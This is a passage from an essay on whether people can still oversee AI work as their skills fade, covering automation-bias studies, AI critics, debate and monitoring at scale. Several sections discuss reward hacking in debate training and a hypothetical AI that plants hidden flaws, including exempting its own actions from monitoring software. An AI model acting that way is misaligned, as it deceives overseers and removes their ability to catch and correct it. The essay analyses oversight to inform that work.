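Researchers can test this by giving people AI advice that contains deliberate errors. Radiology is a convenient field because beginners and experts can do the same task. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents (doctors in specialist training) written descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases. Each case came with an AI estimate of the cancer risk, and about half of these estimates were badly wrong. The residents then chose what to do next, such as a biopsy or a routine screening a year later.

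When the AI's estimate was wrong, residents in their first three years chose correctly in 45.3 per cent of cases. Those in their fourth and fifth years, who had all completed a rotation in breast radiology, chose correctly in 89.3 per cent. The gap between the groups was 44 percentage points, compared with 13 when the estimate was right. The experiment had no cases without AI, so it did not measure how much wrong estimates lowered the junior residents' accuracy or how much right ones raised it. The residents also read descriptions instead of images.

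*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which more experienced readers did much worse. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Experiment | Readers | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
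|---|---|---|---|
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Residents, years 1–3 | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Residents, years 4–5 | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In both experiments, the more experienced readers caught more of the AI's errors. But even the very experienced radiologists, who could presumably read a mammogram well on their own, misread more than half the cases that the AI got wrong.

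Neither experiment tested people without AI, but *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes one that did. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without an AI that marked possible aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. Some of its marks were false. Inexperienced readers judged the falsely marked scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

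Without the AI's help, the three groups had judged these scans almost equally well, so a test of unaided performance would not have revealed which readers the AI would mislead. With so few readers, the pattern could be partly chance, but it is a reason to doubt that doing a task and catching an AI's errors are the same skill. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports a smaller difference in the same direction, with wrong AI feedback lowering accuracy by 9.6 per cent among radiography students and 4.3 per cent among qualified radiographers.

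Training people to use AI critically does not solve the problem either. In a trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors took a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output, and then diagnosed six written cases. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, those whose AI advice contained errors in three cases scored 14 points lower overall than those who got error-free advice. If the errors affected only those three cases, the loss on them averaged about 28 points. The doctors were free to ignore the AI, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 30 per cent did not consult it.

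People miss many AI errors outside medicine too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 44 per cent of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of the correct ratings. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the American law school admission test with help from an AI that got 60 per cent of them right. People who saw only the AI's answers scored 48.5 per cent, which is worse than if they had copied every answer. Those who also saw its explanations scored 72.5 per cent, and they answered correctly in 47.5 per cent of the cases where the AI was wrong. The explanations helped people check the AI without first making them better at the task.

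Some failures to catch an AI's errors have little to do with skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants corrected fewer of an AI's errors if the correction took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 software developers, only a quarter said they read every line of AI-written code before running it, and all but one had accepted code that turned out to contain a subtle bug. Those who read more carefully reported fewer such bugs, and many of the others might have caught theirs by doing the same.

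People also reject AI advice that is correct. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that both people at the US Military Academy at West Point and members of the general public rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. An overseer who rejected everything would catch every error, so good oversight also requires accepting correct work. Experience may affect how readily people trust AI as well as how ably they check it. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) analysed accounts from 527 researchers who write code. Their methods of checking varied little with experience, but the less experienced trusted the AI more than themselves, while the more experienced trusted themselves more than the AI.

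This evidence supports a weaker premise than the one the argument needs. People with more training generally catch more of an AI's errors, but the experiments compare beginners with experts, so they bear mainly on people who never learn a skill. None of them tested whether experts catch fewer errors after losing a skill. Such experts might keep some of the ability they need to check an AI's work. The 747 pilots who had stopped practising navigation still noticed nearly every instrument fault, although they had more trouble diagnosing the faults.

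### When checking is easier than doing

*HAIF* (2026), a guide for teams that work with AI, points out that a developer who could never invent the fastest way to sort a list can still verify that a sorting program works. If the program sorts a thousand names, she only has to confirm that they are in order and that none has been added or lost. But this shows only that the program sorted that list correctly. She needs well-chosen tests or a proof to rule out failures on other lists, such as one with two identical names.

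*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) separates "easy verification", where people can check a result without understanding how the AI produced it, from "shaky verification", where people can make something before they can check it. Mathematical proofs are an example of easy verification. Verification was shaky for the drug thalidomide, because chemists could synthesise it before biologists could verify its long-term side effects. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), which is about university mathematics, argues that overseeing AI takes little competence where its work is easy to check, but a great deal where people are most tempted to trust AI and its errors are hardest to see.

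Software tests are one of the easiest checks to use. A test runs a program on a chosen case and compares the result with the right answer, so reading the result takes no programming skill. But whoever chooses the case must know what the program is for. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) gave AI reviewers small programs, each with a planted bug. Some of the bugs counted as bugs only under the conventions of a particular trade. In one, an aircraft part should have gone for maintenance when it reached its limit on either flying hours or flight cycles, but the program waited until it had reached both. The AI reviewers caught between none and all of the bugs, depending on the model and on how obscure the convention was.

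An excellent programmer who did not know the maintenance rule could easily miss that bug. A mechanic who knew the rule could describe the test that exposes it, even if he couldn't program. The program should send a part for maintenance when the part is over its limit on hours but under its limit on cycles.

Tests offer less protection when an AI writes both the code and the tests. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, AI-written tests can run and pass while detecting faults less well than tests written by people. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research on experienced developers who assumed that code was correct once it had passed its tests. The engineer's tests all passed, even though her new payment program would lose records in a power cut. To find the flaw, she needed to imagine a power cut, and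 people may well learn to do that from having dealt with one.

People can also judge an AI by its results. A grocer who can't forecast demand himself can compare an AI's forecasts with each day's sales, and after a month he will know whether they beat his old method of ordering the same as last week. He needs a sensible measure and a fair comparison, and he could get both wrong, as would a teacher in the Turkish school experiment who judged the chatbots by practice scores. Results are also of little use if they arrive late or the harm is permanent, as when doctors discovered thalidomide's effects in the children of women who had taken it.

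### A proof that nobody has to read

Mathematics is the clearest case in which people can check work they couldn't do themselves. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs so precisely that a small program, the kernel, can verify every step. If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from its definitions and the standard axioms, no matter how long the proof is or whether a person or an AI wrote it.

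Suppose an AI finds a fast quantum algorithm for certain problems about lattices, the regular grids of points that some newer encryption methods are based on. It writes a proof that the algorithm works, and the proof checker Lean accepts it. A reader who could neither find nor follow the proof can still rely on the theorem as written.

A bank that uses lattice encryption would want to know whether the algorithm can break it. The proof does not settle this if the theorem covers one kind of lattice problem and the bank's encryption relies on a related but different one. A cryptographer would have to judge how far the result carries over. She would need knowledge of the field, but not the ability to discover the algorithm herself.

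Someone also has to judge whether a formal statement has the intended meaning. Suppose an AI is asked to prove that the prime numbers never run out. The right formal statement is that for every whole number n there is a prime p greater than n:

∀ n, ∃ p, p > n and p is prime.

Now suppose the AI leaves out one condition:

∀ n, ∃ p, p is prime.

This states only that for every n there is a prime number, and the number 2 is enough to prove it. Lean's kernel would accept that proof because it is valid, even though the statement is the wrong one and has nothing to do with whether the primes run out.

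Most readers would spot an omission in a single line, but a modern theorem may depend on dozens of definitions, and a flaw in any of them can change its meaning. For example, a security theorem might rule out any attacker recovering a key, but its definition of an attacker might cover only those who see the encrypted messages and nothing else. Real attackers have also recovered keys by timing how long a device takes to decrypt. Lean's conventions can also mislead newcomers, because it evaluates 2 − 3 as 0 when the numbers are natural numbers.

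Checking the statement takes far less work than checking the proof and requires a different skill. But mathematicians usually learn what a definition means by proving things with it and finding out where it fails. A student who has had AI write all her proofs may be unable to see that a definition is too narrow. *Ascertaining Learning* argues that the competence people need to oversee AI is the kind that AI-assisted study is least likely to build. If so, a checker doesn't have to be able to do the task she is checking, but she may need to have done many easier ones.

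### AI critics

Where no kernel can check the work, another AI can look for mistakes and report them to a person. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of AI systems. The best found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93 because they missed different errors, unlike two radiologists who learned from the same machine and miss what it misses.

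All seven errors that no system found were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. A reader has to know that a paper should report how many participants dropped out to notice that it doesn't. Someone who has run experiments may be more likely to ask. Litvak did not count false alarms, so nobody knows how much sound work the systems flagged as wrong.

AI critics differ widely in how many errors they catch. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) measures how well AI systems find planted errors in papers on astrophysics and machine learning. On one broad class of error, the best systems caught 82.2 per cent in astrophysics and 84.4 per cent in machine learning. Two systems tuned on machine-learning papers caught at most 2.8 per cent of errors overall, even in that field. A person choosing a critic by its description could easily have picked one of those two.

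In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers. Researchers who examined each one confirmed 263, or about five in six, and the other 53 were false alarms. In a separate test, the checker found 60 per cent of 90 planted mistakes. Confirming a mistake is much easier than finding it, so an AI critic lowers the skill a person needs. But someone still needs enough skill to reject the false alarms and decide which of the real mistakes matter. The checker and the researchers agreed on only 62 of the 86 mistakes that the researchers considered more substantive. *Vibe Coding* likewise concludes that, in AI-written software, AI is better at finding bugs than at telling which of its findings are real.

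A good critic may also lead an organisation to let its own expertise decline. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) describes a mathematical model of an organisation that can detect errors using ordinary evidence, an automatic checker or human experts. If the checker can catch at least half of the errors without expert help, any improvement to it reduces how much the organisation invests in expertise. This saving is sensible while the checker works, but it leaves fewer people who could tell if the checker stopped working.

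### Debate and other kinds of scalable oversight

Critics are one part of scalable oversight, whose methods often turn a hard judgement into easier ones. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by combining answers to simpler ones. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge, who may be a person or another AI. Suppose one system claims the new payment program is safe, and its opponent points to the line that keeps payments in memory. The judge then has to assess one line instead of thirty files. Debate relies on false claims being harder to defend than to refute.

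Early experiments comparing debate with consultancy gave mixed results. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes consultancy as a setup in which a single AI argues for one answer, which may be wrong, and the judge can only question it. Julian Michael and colleagues in 2023 and Akbir Khan and colleagues in 2024 found that judges did better with debate than with consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Much of the benefit may have come from debaters quoting the hidden text. In a 2024 study by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, debate helped less consistently when judges could see everything.

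In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on scientific and technological subjects that few of them knew well. By design, about half began with a false belief about the subject. One group chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. In another group, which had a single AI consultant instead, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could be due to chance.

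Debate therefore helped people who could not have worked out the answer themselves, but random guessing would have scored 50 per cent. Groups reached 65.3 per cent when the researchers combined their members' votes and gave more weight to confident ones, which still left about one verdict in three wrong. An overseer with no expertise would do better with such debates than without them, but would still be far from safe.

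Debate did not reliably help weaker AI judges. It raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, but lowered that of a small model, Gemma-3-4B, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to discuss a debate until they agreed, their accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent, because judges tended to go along with the majority. When panels of seven judges drawn from different models held discussions, their accuracy rose from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent.

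*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) comes closest to testing whether a judge must be able to do the task. In this version, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, one AI proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, another copy of that AI agrees or disagrees, and a weaker AI decides whether the solution is right. The researchers also measured how many of the problems each judge could solve alone. The last column of the table gives the change, compared with consultancy, in a score out of 100 for telling right solutions from wrong ones.

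| Debaters | Judge | Task | Judge solves alone | Change with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 52.0% | −0.2 |

A judge that could solve one puzzle in eight gained as much from debate as one that could solve two-thirds of its problems. The two judges that gained nothing could solve more than half. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Almost all the benefit came from a single critique, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

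This is good evidence against the strict premise, though it comes from five pairs of AI models, with no human judges. The tasks are also well suited to checking, because a critic can name an input on which the program fails and the judge can work through it step by step. Judges who treated the critic's objection as just another opinion did not benefit from it.

Developers also want to use debate to train AI. In training, a model can learn to win its judge's approval without getting better at the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker AI as the judge. When the judge saw only the model's solutions, its approval kept rising while the solutions became less accurate. When a critic also argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for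 much longer. The model's best accuracy was 72.6 per cent without the critic, 74.7 per cent with it, and 77.3 per cent when trained on the true answers. Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on the true answers.

The method worked only because the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew longer and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues could measure such failures because they had the right answer to every problem. Someone who trained a model this way to write legal advice would have no list of right answers, and would need to know enough law to notice that the judge was rewarding bad advice.

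Different judges do better with different methods. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests a method in which two AI systems work through their disagreement together instead of arguing to win. The weakest judges did 6.3 per cent better on average with this method than with debate, while two stronger groups did 3.7 and 2.8 per cent worse. The best method for overseers may therefore change if they lose skill.

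### Which tasks can people still check?

People can still check some work they have lost the skill to do if they can recognise the right answer, run a test that can expose a wrong one, or see the results soon.

| Task for the AI | What can check it | What the person still needs | Can people check it without the skill to do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort records or draw up a timetable | A simple rule | To know the rule | Yes |
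| Forecast next week's sales | The actual sales | A sensible measure and a fair comparison | Yes |
| Prove a theorem in Lean | The kernel | To understand the statement and its definitions | Yes for the proof, less so for the statement |
| Write ordinary software | Tests and AI critics | To know what the program must do and how it could fail | Partly |
| Read a scan | A second reader, and later the patient's health | To recognise disease | Poorly, until the outcome is known |
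| Decide which line of research to pursue | Argument between experts | To judge what matters in the field | Hardly at all |

The same task can move between these rows. A program that calculates a discount is easy to test, but one that must run a power station safely for forty years is not. A scan becomes easier to check if the hospital can do a biopsy the same week. An AI's advice on a company's strategy is harder to check than the forecast it might resemble, because if the company follows the advice, nobody will find out what would have happened otherwise.

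Scalable oversight can break an open-ended question into smaller ones, but some of those will be open-ended too. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives an example from AI safety research. To judge whether a new AI system is secretly pursuing its own aims, people may have to decide how relevant an experiment on a different, deliberately flawed model is to the new one. Experts may disagree about that, and a mistake would undermine any safety argument that relied on the experiment. Dividing up the question helps only if people can judge the parts better than the whole, and nobody yet knows how often they can in this field.

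In this kind of work, doing and checking require nearly the same skill. An experienced researcher spends much of her time deciding which results to believe and which experiment is worth running, and she would use the same judgement to review an AI's choices. If that judgement declined after ten years without use, she would have little else to check the AI's choices with, and because feedback is slow, she would have few chances to notice the decline.

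A person could practise the skill of checking without doing the whole job. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* suggests that simulations, independent diagnosis and specially designed exercises might replace some of the routine work people used to learn from. In medical education, simulation with deliberate practice has taught certain skills better than traditional clinical training. A radiologist can form her own opinion of a scan before she sees the AI's, and find out within weeks which was right. No exercise can train a researcher equally well to choose a research programme, because it may take twenty years to find out which choice was right.

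## Could overseers who kept all their skills check advanced AI?

Practice can't keep an overseer ahead of an AI that has become better than any person at the task. The best chess players now train with computers and are probably stronger than any earlier generation, but since the mid-2000s none has been able to match the best programs. A grandmaster who thinks such a program has blundered is usually wrong, so he can't supervise it even though he has lost none of his skill.

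Oversight can therefore weaken because people fall below their own best or because AI rises above it. A simple equation separates the two:

AI ability − present human ability = (AI ability − best human ability) + (best human ability − present human ability).

Best human ability here means how well people do a task with full training and regular practice. The first bracket is the AI's lead over such people, which is negative while they are still better than the AI. The second is the human shortfall, and only this part is skill atrophy, or never-skilling in newcomers who never learned the task.

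Suppose an AI scores 90 on a test of contract law and lawyers in full practice score 70. The lawyers who supervise the AI have let it do their drafting for years and now score 60. Retraining could close the 10-point gap between them and lawyers in full practice, but they would still trail the AI by 20 points.

However, ability isn't really a single number. Margondai and colleagues cite a comparison on research engineering tasks in which the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but half as high when both had 32 hours. The comparison dates from 2025 or earlier, and agents can now work for much longer, but it illustrates how the time allowed can determine which side leads. Doing a task and checking it are also different abilities. The equation works for either, as long as every term measures the same one.

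### Where AI has passed the experts

GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. When it came out in late 2023, experts with doctoral-level training answered 65 per cent correctly, or 74 per cent after excluding mistakes they recognised themselves. The best AI model scored 39 per cent. By 2026 the leading model scored about 94 per cent, according to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*. In about three years, the best AI score went from 35 points below the experts' higher figure to 20 points above it.

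The article uses these scores to argue that human oversight "quietly depreciates" as AI takes over the work that keeps overseers competent. But the scores are not evidence of that, because the experts took the test only once, in 2023, and all the change is in the AI's scores. Regular practice might keep an expert at 74 per cent, but there is no reason to think it would raise her score to 94.

Exam questions with known answers don't closely resemble an overseer's work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) came closer, using 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A world expert could solve most of them in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, at an average cost of under $3 each.

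At first, Astra seemed to have failed several more. When the researchers consulted the specialists again, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. After the specialists corrected these errors, Astra's answers turned out to be right.

Disuse probably doesn't explain the specialists' errors. They were active researchers who chose problems in their own fields, often adapting them from their recent papers. Even so, anyone who had relied on their solutions to check the AI would have rejected correct work.

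The specialists recognised their mistakes when they looked again, so they could still settle a disagreement with Astra if they knew there was one. If a specialist and Astra had made the same mistake, their answers would have matched and nobody would have had a reason to look again.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) found the same problem on a larger scale. They asked physicists to review AI models' answers that graders had marked wrong on six physics tests. On the three tests drawn from existing exercises and exams, the physicists blamed the AI in only 4 of 152 cases. In the others, either the question or its official solution was faulty, or the grader had rejected a correct answer. One automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the official solution was written as √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

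The physicists also repaired 29 of the 50 questions on a test of condensed matter theory. This is good evidence that skilled people with enough time can still check AI in physics. But checking answers that a model can produce in minutes took a large team of professors and graduate researchers, each reviewing questions from their own subfield.

The errors that remain are also getting harder to see. In the study by Chandra and colleagues, two weaker models applied formulas for a five-dimensional spacetime to a four-dimensional problem, a mistake an expert would spot at once. Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, made fewer and subtler errors. In one problem it took its starting data from a related paper instead of the question, an error a reader could miss even after following every step of the calculation.

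Reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of an AI's errors as it improves, even if they keep all their skills. Correct answers can be misleading too. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) tested 39 models on problems in quantum field theory. The strongest got more than 95 per cent right, but models sometimes reached the right answer by reasoning that did not support it. A reviewer who looks only at the final answer will miss this, and may trust the model on a problem where the same reasoning leads to a wrong answer.

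### More work than people can read

A person can also be better than an AI at every part of a task and still be unable to check all the AI's work, because there is too much of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added in May 2026, and that a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Claude's share had passed 90 per cent by September. Over the third quarter, each engineer's daily code was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to a stock-market filing covered in 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026).

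Suppose an engineer needed one hour a day in 2024 to read her new code carefully. Eight times as much code would take her a full working day, and 45 times as much would take 45 hours. If better skills doubled her reading speed, she would still need 22.5 hours for the larger amount. Anthropic points out that lines of code overstate how much more its engineers achieve, but somebody still has to read the extra lines or leave them unread.

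The company now has an automated Claude reviewer read each proposed change. A test on past changes found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the claude.ai website. The company's engineers had missed all of these bugs, so an AI checker can find bugs that skilled people overlook. But because the test covered only bugs that people had missed, it can't show how many of the bugs people catch would get past the AI.

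Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research and development is done by AI and how well people oversee it. By August 2026, Claude led about 26 per cent of this work at Anthropic, up from less than 1 per cent in February, though it did not work fully autonomously on any part of it. These figures are estimates based on ratings by Claude models, which are the kind of system people are trying to oversee.

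About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time that month, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. They made more than a billion decisions, and an automatic screen blocked about 21,000 of them, or one in 47,000. A second system reads what agents have already done. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

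A human therefore sees about one flagged transcript in 2,000. Most of the others may well be harmless, but the reviewers' skill doesn't help with transcripts they never open. They depend on the software to rank the worst ones first, so the skill of the people who design and test the ranking matters more.

Non-programmers also have too much to read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

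Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents erodes the overseer's skills, but several of the difficulties they describe would defeat even an expert who had lost none of hers. An agent takes steps faster than she can review them, and it asks for her approval so often that she stops reading the requests. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening.

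### Fewer errors, worse oversight

Worse oversight does not always lead to more harm, because a better AI makes fewer mistakes. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 pieces of work, 100 of them wrong, and its reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors and miss 20. A few years later, a better AI produces another 1,000 pieces, 20 of them wrong. The reviewers now catch 40 per cent of the errors, but they miss only 12.

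Now suppose each batch also contains five flaws that the AI deliberately inserted and tried to hide, and that reviewers catch them at the same rates.

| | Earlier AI | Later AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | 100 | 20 |
| Share of errors and flaws caught | 80% | 40% |
| Ordinary errors missed | 20 | 12 |
| Hidden flaws | 5 | 5 |
| Hidden flaws missed | 1 | 3 |
| Total missed | 21 | 15 |

The total number of failures still falls, but the harm they do could rise, and a manager who counted every failure equally would miss this. If a hidden flaw does c times as much harm as an ordinary error, total harm goes from 20 + c in the earlier period to 12 + 3c in the later one, which is an increase whenever c is more than 4. If c is 10, for example, total harm rises from 30 to 42.

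The figures are invented, but there is good reason to treat ordinary errors and planted flaws differently. An AI makes fewer ordinary errors as it becomes more capable, but greater capability doesn't reduce the number of flaws it plants, because those depend on its goals. If anything, a more capable AI will hide them better, so it is generous to assume that reviewers catch planted flaws as often as ordinary errors.

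Ordinary errors also tend to get noticed. If a payment program loses records, customers complain and the engineer learns what she missed. But suppose an AI that writes software for monitoring other agents leaves in an exception for its own actions. The software passes its tests and works well for months, and nobody complains. The flaw matters only when the AI does something the software should have caught, and by then people have lost their means of noticing. One such missed flaw could do more damage than all 12 ordinary errors, so catch rates matter for AI safety even when an AI's overall record is improving.

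Either of the two causes in the equation, lost skill or subtler errors, could explain the fall in the catch rate from 80 to 40 per cent. If the later AI's errors are so subtle that reviewers who had kept all their skills would catch only half of them, those reviewers would miss 10 of the 20 ordinary errors. Lost skill would then account for only 2 of the 12 that present reviewers miss. If fully skilled reviewers would still catch 80 per cent, they would miss 4, and lost skill would account for the other 8. Researchers could find out which case is closer to the truth by giving the same work to reviewers who have kept practising and to reviewers who have not. Comparing this year's catch rate with last year's would not separate the two causes, because the AI has changed as well.

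### Disuse or complexity?

This evidence fits the primitivist claim about complexity better than the one about disuse. The physicists whose solutions contained errors were still doing physics, and the engineers who cannot read 45 times as much code could not have done so in 2024 either.

The speed of the change also suggests that complexity, rather than atrophy, opened the gap between overseers and AI. If skills fade at roughly the rates in the simple model of practice and decay, a veteran who gives up nine-tenths of her practice has fallen less than a third of the way to her new level after a year. Margondai and colleagues report that AI went from well below the experts to above them on GPQA in about a year. Atrophy is too slow to have caused that change, though it may widen the gap later.

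But Kaczynski's version of the claim goes further than the evidence supports. In paragraph 173, he imagined decisions so complex that people could not make them intelligently. The physicists could still follow Astra's solutions well enough to see who was right, and an AI critic can sometimes reduce a hard judgement to one that a person can make. At Anthropic, much of the difficulty is the number of transcripts. Anyone may be able to understand a single transcript, but 100,000 a week are too many for people to read.

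The evidence supports the more modest claim that AI already does some work too well, and much more work too fast, for people to check all of it unaided. It does not show that people would be unable to check the most important decisions if they could identify them.

### Where lost skill still decides the outcome

Atrophy matters most where the AI is only slightly better than fully skilled overseers, or worse than them. Suppose the AI in the contract law example scored 65 instead of 90. Lawyers in full practice, who score 70, would still outperform it, but the supervisors who have slipped to 60 would not. Their shortfall would be due entirely to lost skill, and retraining would put them ahead again.

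Some important work is still in this position. Chandra and colleagues report that agents choose less interesting physics problems than people do, and are poor at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the first proves too hard. They base this on their own experience and conversations, not measurements. Anthropic likewise thinks people are still better at choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach.

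Expertise also seems to help people direct AI. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent. People made most of the decisions about what to do, and the agent did more work per instruction for those who knew more about the subject. Experts may bring tasks that suit the agent better, so this is only moderate evidence that their knowledge caused the difference.

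People may not keep this advantage for long. For *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It gave several Claude models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another Claude, given the outcome of the session, compared their suggestions with what the researcher had done. It rated the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 better in 51 per cent of cases, and the suggestion from the best model of April 2026 better in 64 per cent.

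The researchers had already gone wrong at each of these moments, so the models had an easy standard to beat, and the judge was also a Claude model. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is more informative than either figure. If that rise continues, experts who keep their skills will gain only a few more years of being able to judge an AI's research choices for themselves. Those years could still be very valuable, because people will use them to decide how much to entrust to the next systems.

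Skill also matters where AI is already ahead, because someone has to settle disputes like the ones over Astra's answers. A physicist who had not done a long calculation for ten years might have defended her faulty solution, or accepted Astra's without understanding why. The specialists did better than that, even though none of them could have matched Astra across all 50 problems.

The next generation has to acquire this ability too. Supervisors often give problems like those in *TheoPhysEval* to graduate students starting research, because solving them teaches the literature and the techniques. Chandra and colleagues think many such problems are no longer suitable first projects unless everyone understands that the purpose is practice, since an agent can produce the result for a few dollars. A student can still work through one, but she no longer gets an original result, and she may wonder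 why she should spend three weeks on it.

Employers may also have less reason to train beginners. Wilmers and colleagues found that junior technical posts made up a smaller share of Anthropic's hiring as its use of agents grew. Hiring managers put more weight on autonomy and judgement, and less on technical expertise. Anthropic is an unusual company, so this is weak evidence about the whole profession. But if other employers follow the same pattern, fewer people may develop the judgement employers want, because many of those who have it now acquired it while doing the technical work that beginners used to do.

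This kind of loss would be easy to overlook. If fewer people learn physics thoroughly, the best physicists of 2050 may be weaker than those of 2026. A researcher who measured human ability by the best physicists of 2050 would see no decline, and would attribute the whole gap between people and AI to progress in AI. She would need to know how well people can do with full training and years of practice, but by then there may be nobody with that background left to test.

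## Can people use AI and still keep their skills and the option of switching it off?

Finding a fault in an AI system is of limited use to people who cannot manage without the system. Suppose a hospital's AI reads 400 scans a day. Eight radiologists used to read 50 each, but the hospital now employs only two. One of them notices that the AI has begun to miss a certain kind of small tumour. If she has it switched off, she and her colleague can read only 100 scans a day, so the queue grows by 300 patients a day and reaches 1,500 after five working days. She may well leave it on, because some of those patients have tumours that even the faulty AI would have found.

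She has lost no skill, but the hospital is short of radiologists. If other hospitals have made the same choice, it will have nobody to hire until new radiologists finish several years of specialist training. The lock-in claim, that people cannot reverse their dependence on a technology, is therefore partly about how many people can do the work, and testing one person's skill does not measure that.

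In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) point out that a person may be unable to intervene in a system even when it needs their approval. For example, no trader is fast enough to intervene in high-frequency trading. They propose training people's practical judgement, with soldiers as their main example. Better judgement might help the radiologist decide when to stop the AI, but she would still be six colleagues short.

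### Keeping a fallback

The US Navy let a backup skill lapse and then tried to restore it. Naval officers used to practice celestial navigation, using a sextant to measure the height of the sun and stars above the horizon and work out their position. In 2000 the Navy began replacing sextants and charts with computers, according to Michigan Public (2016). Rear Admiral Michael White, the head of training, explained that young officers had to learn a complex electronic system and that "we don't have infinite training time available". The Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation in 2006.

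The U.S. Naval Academy began teaching celestial navigation again in 2015. In *Charting a New Course*, Arneson (2015) mentioned electrical failures, satellite malfunctions and cyberattacks as reasons a ship might lose GPS. According to Ocean Navigator, the Navy had already restored the training in 2011 for navigators and assistant navigators on surface warships.

The revival took little class time, but it did not restore much skill. The Academy's course includes only three hours on celestial navigation. HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars* reports that students learn the theory but probably won't be plotting courses by the stars right away. Nearly 600 midshipmen also got some practice on summer cruises. GPS is accurate to within yards, while even a skilled navigator using the stars may be off by several miles. An error that large is tolerable in the middle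 of an ocean but dangerous in a narrow strait.

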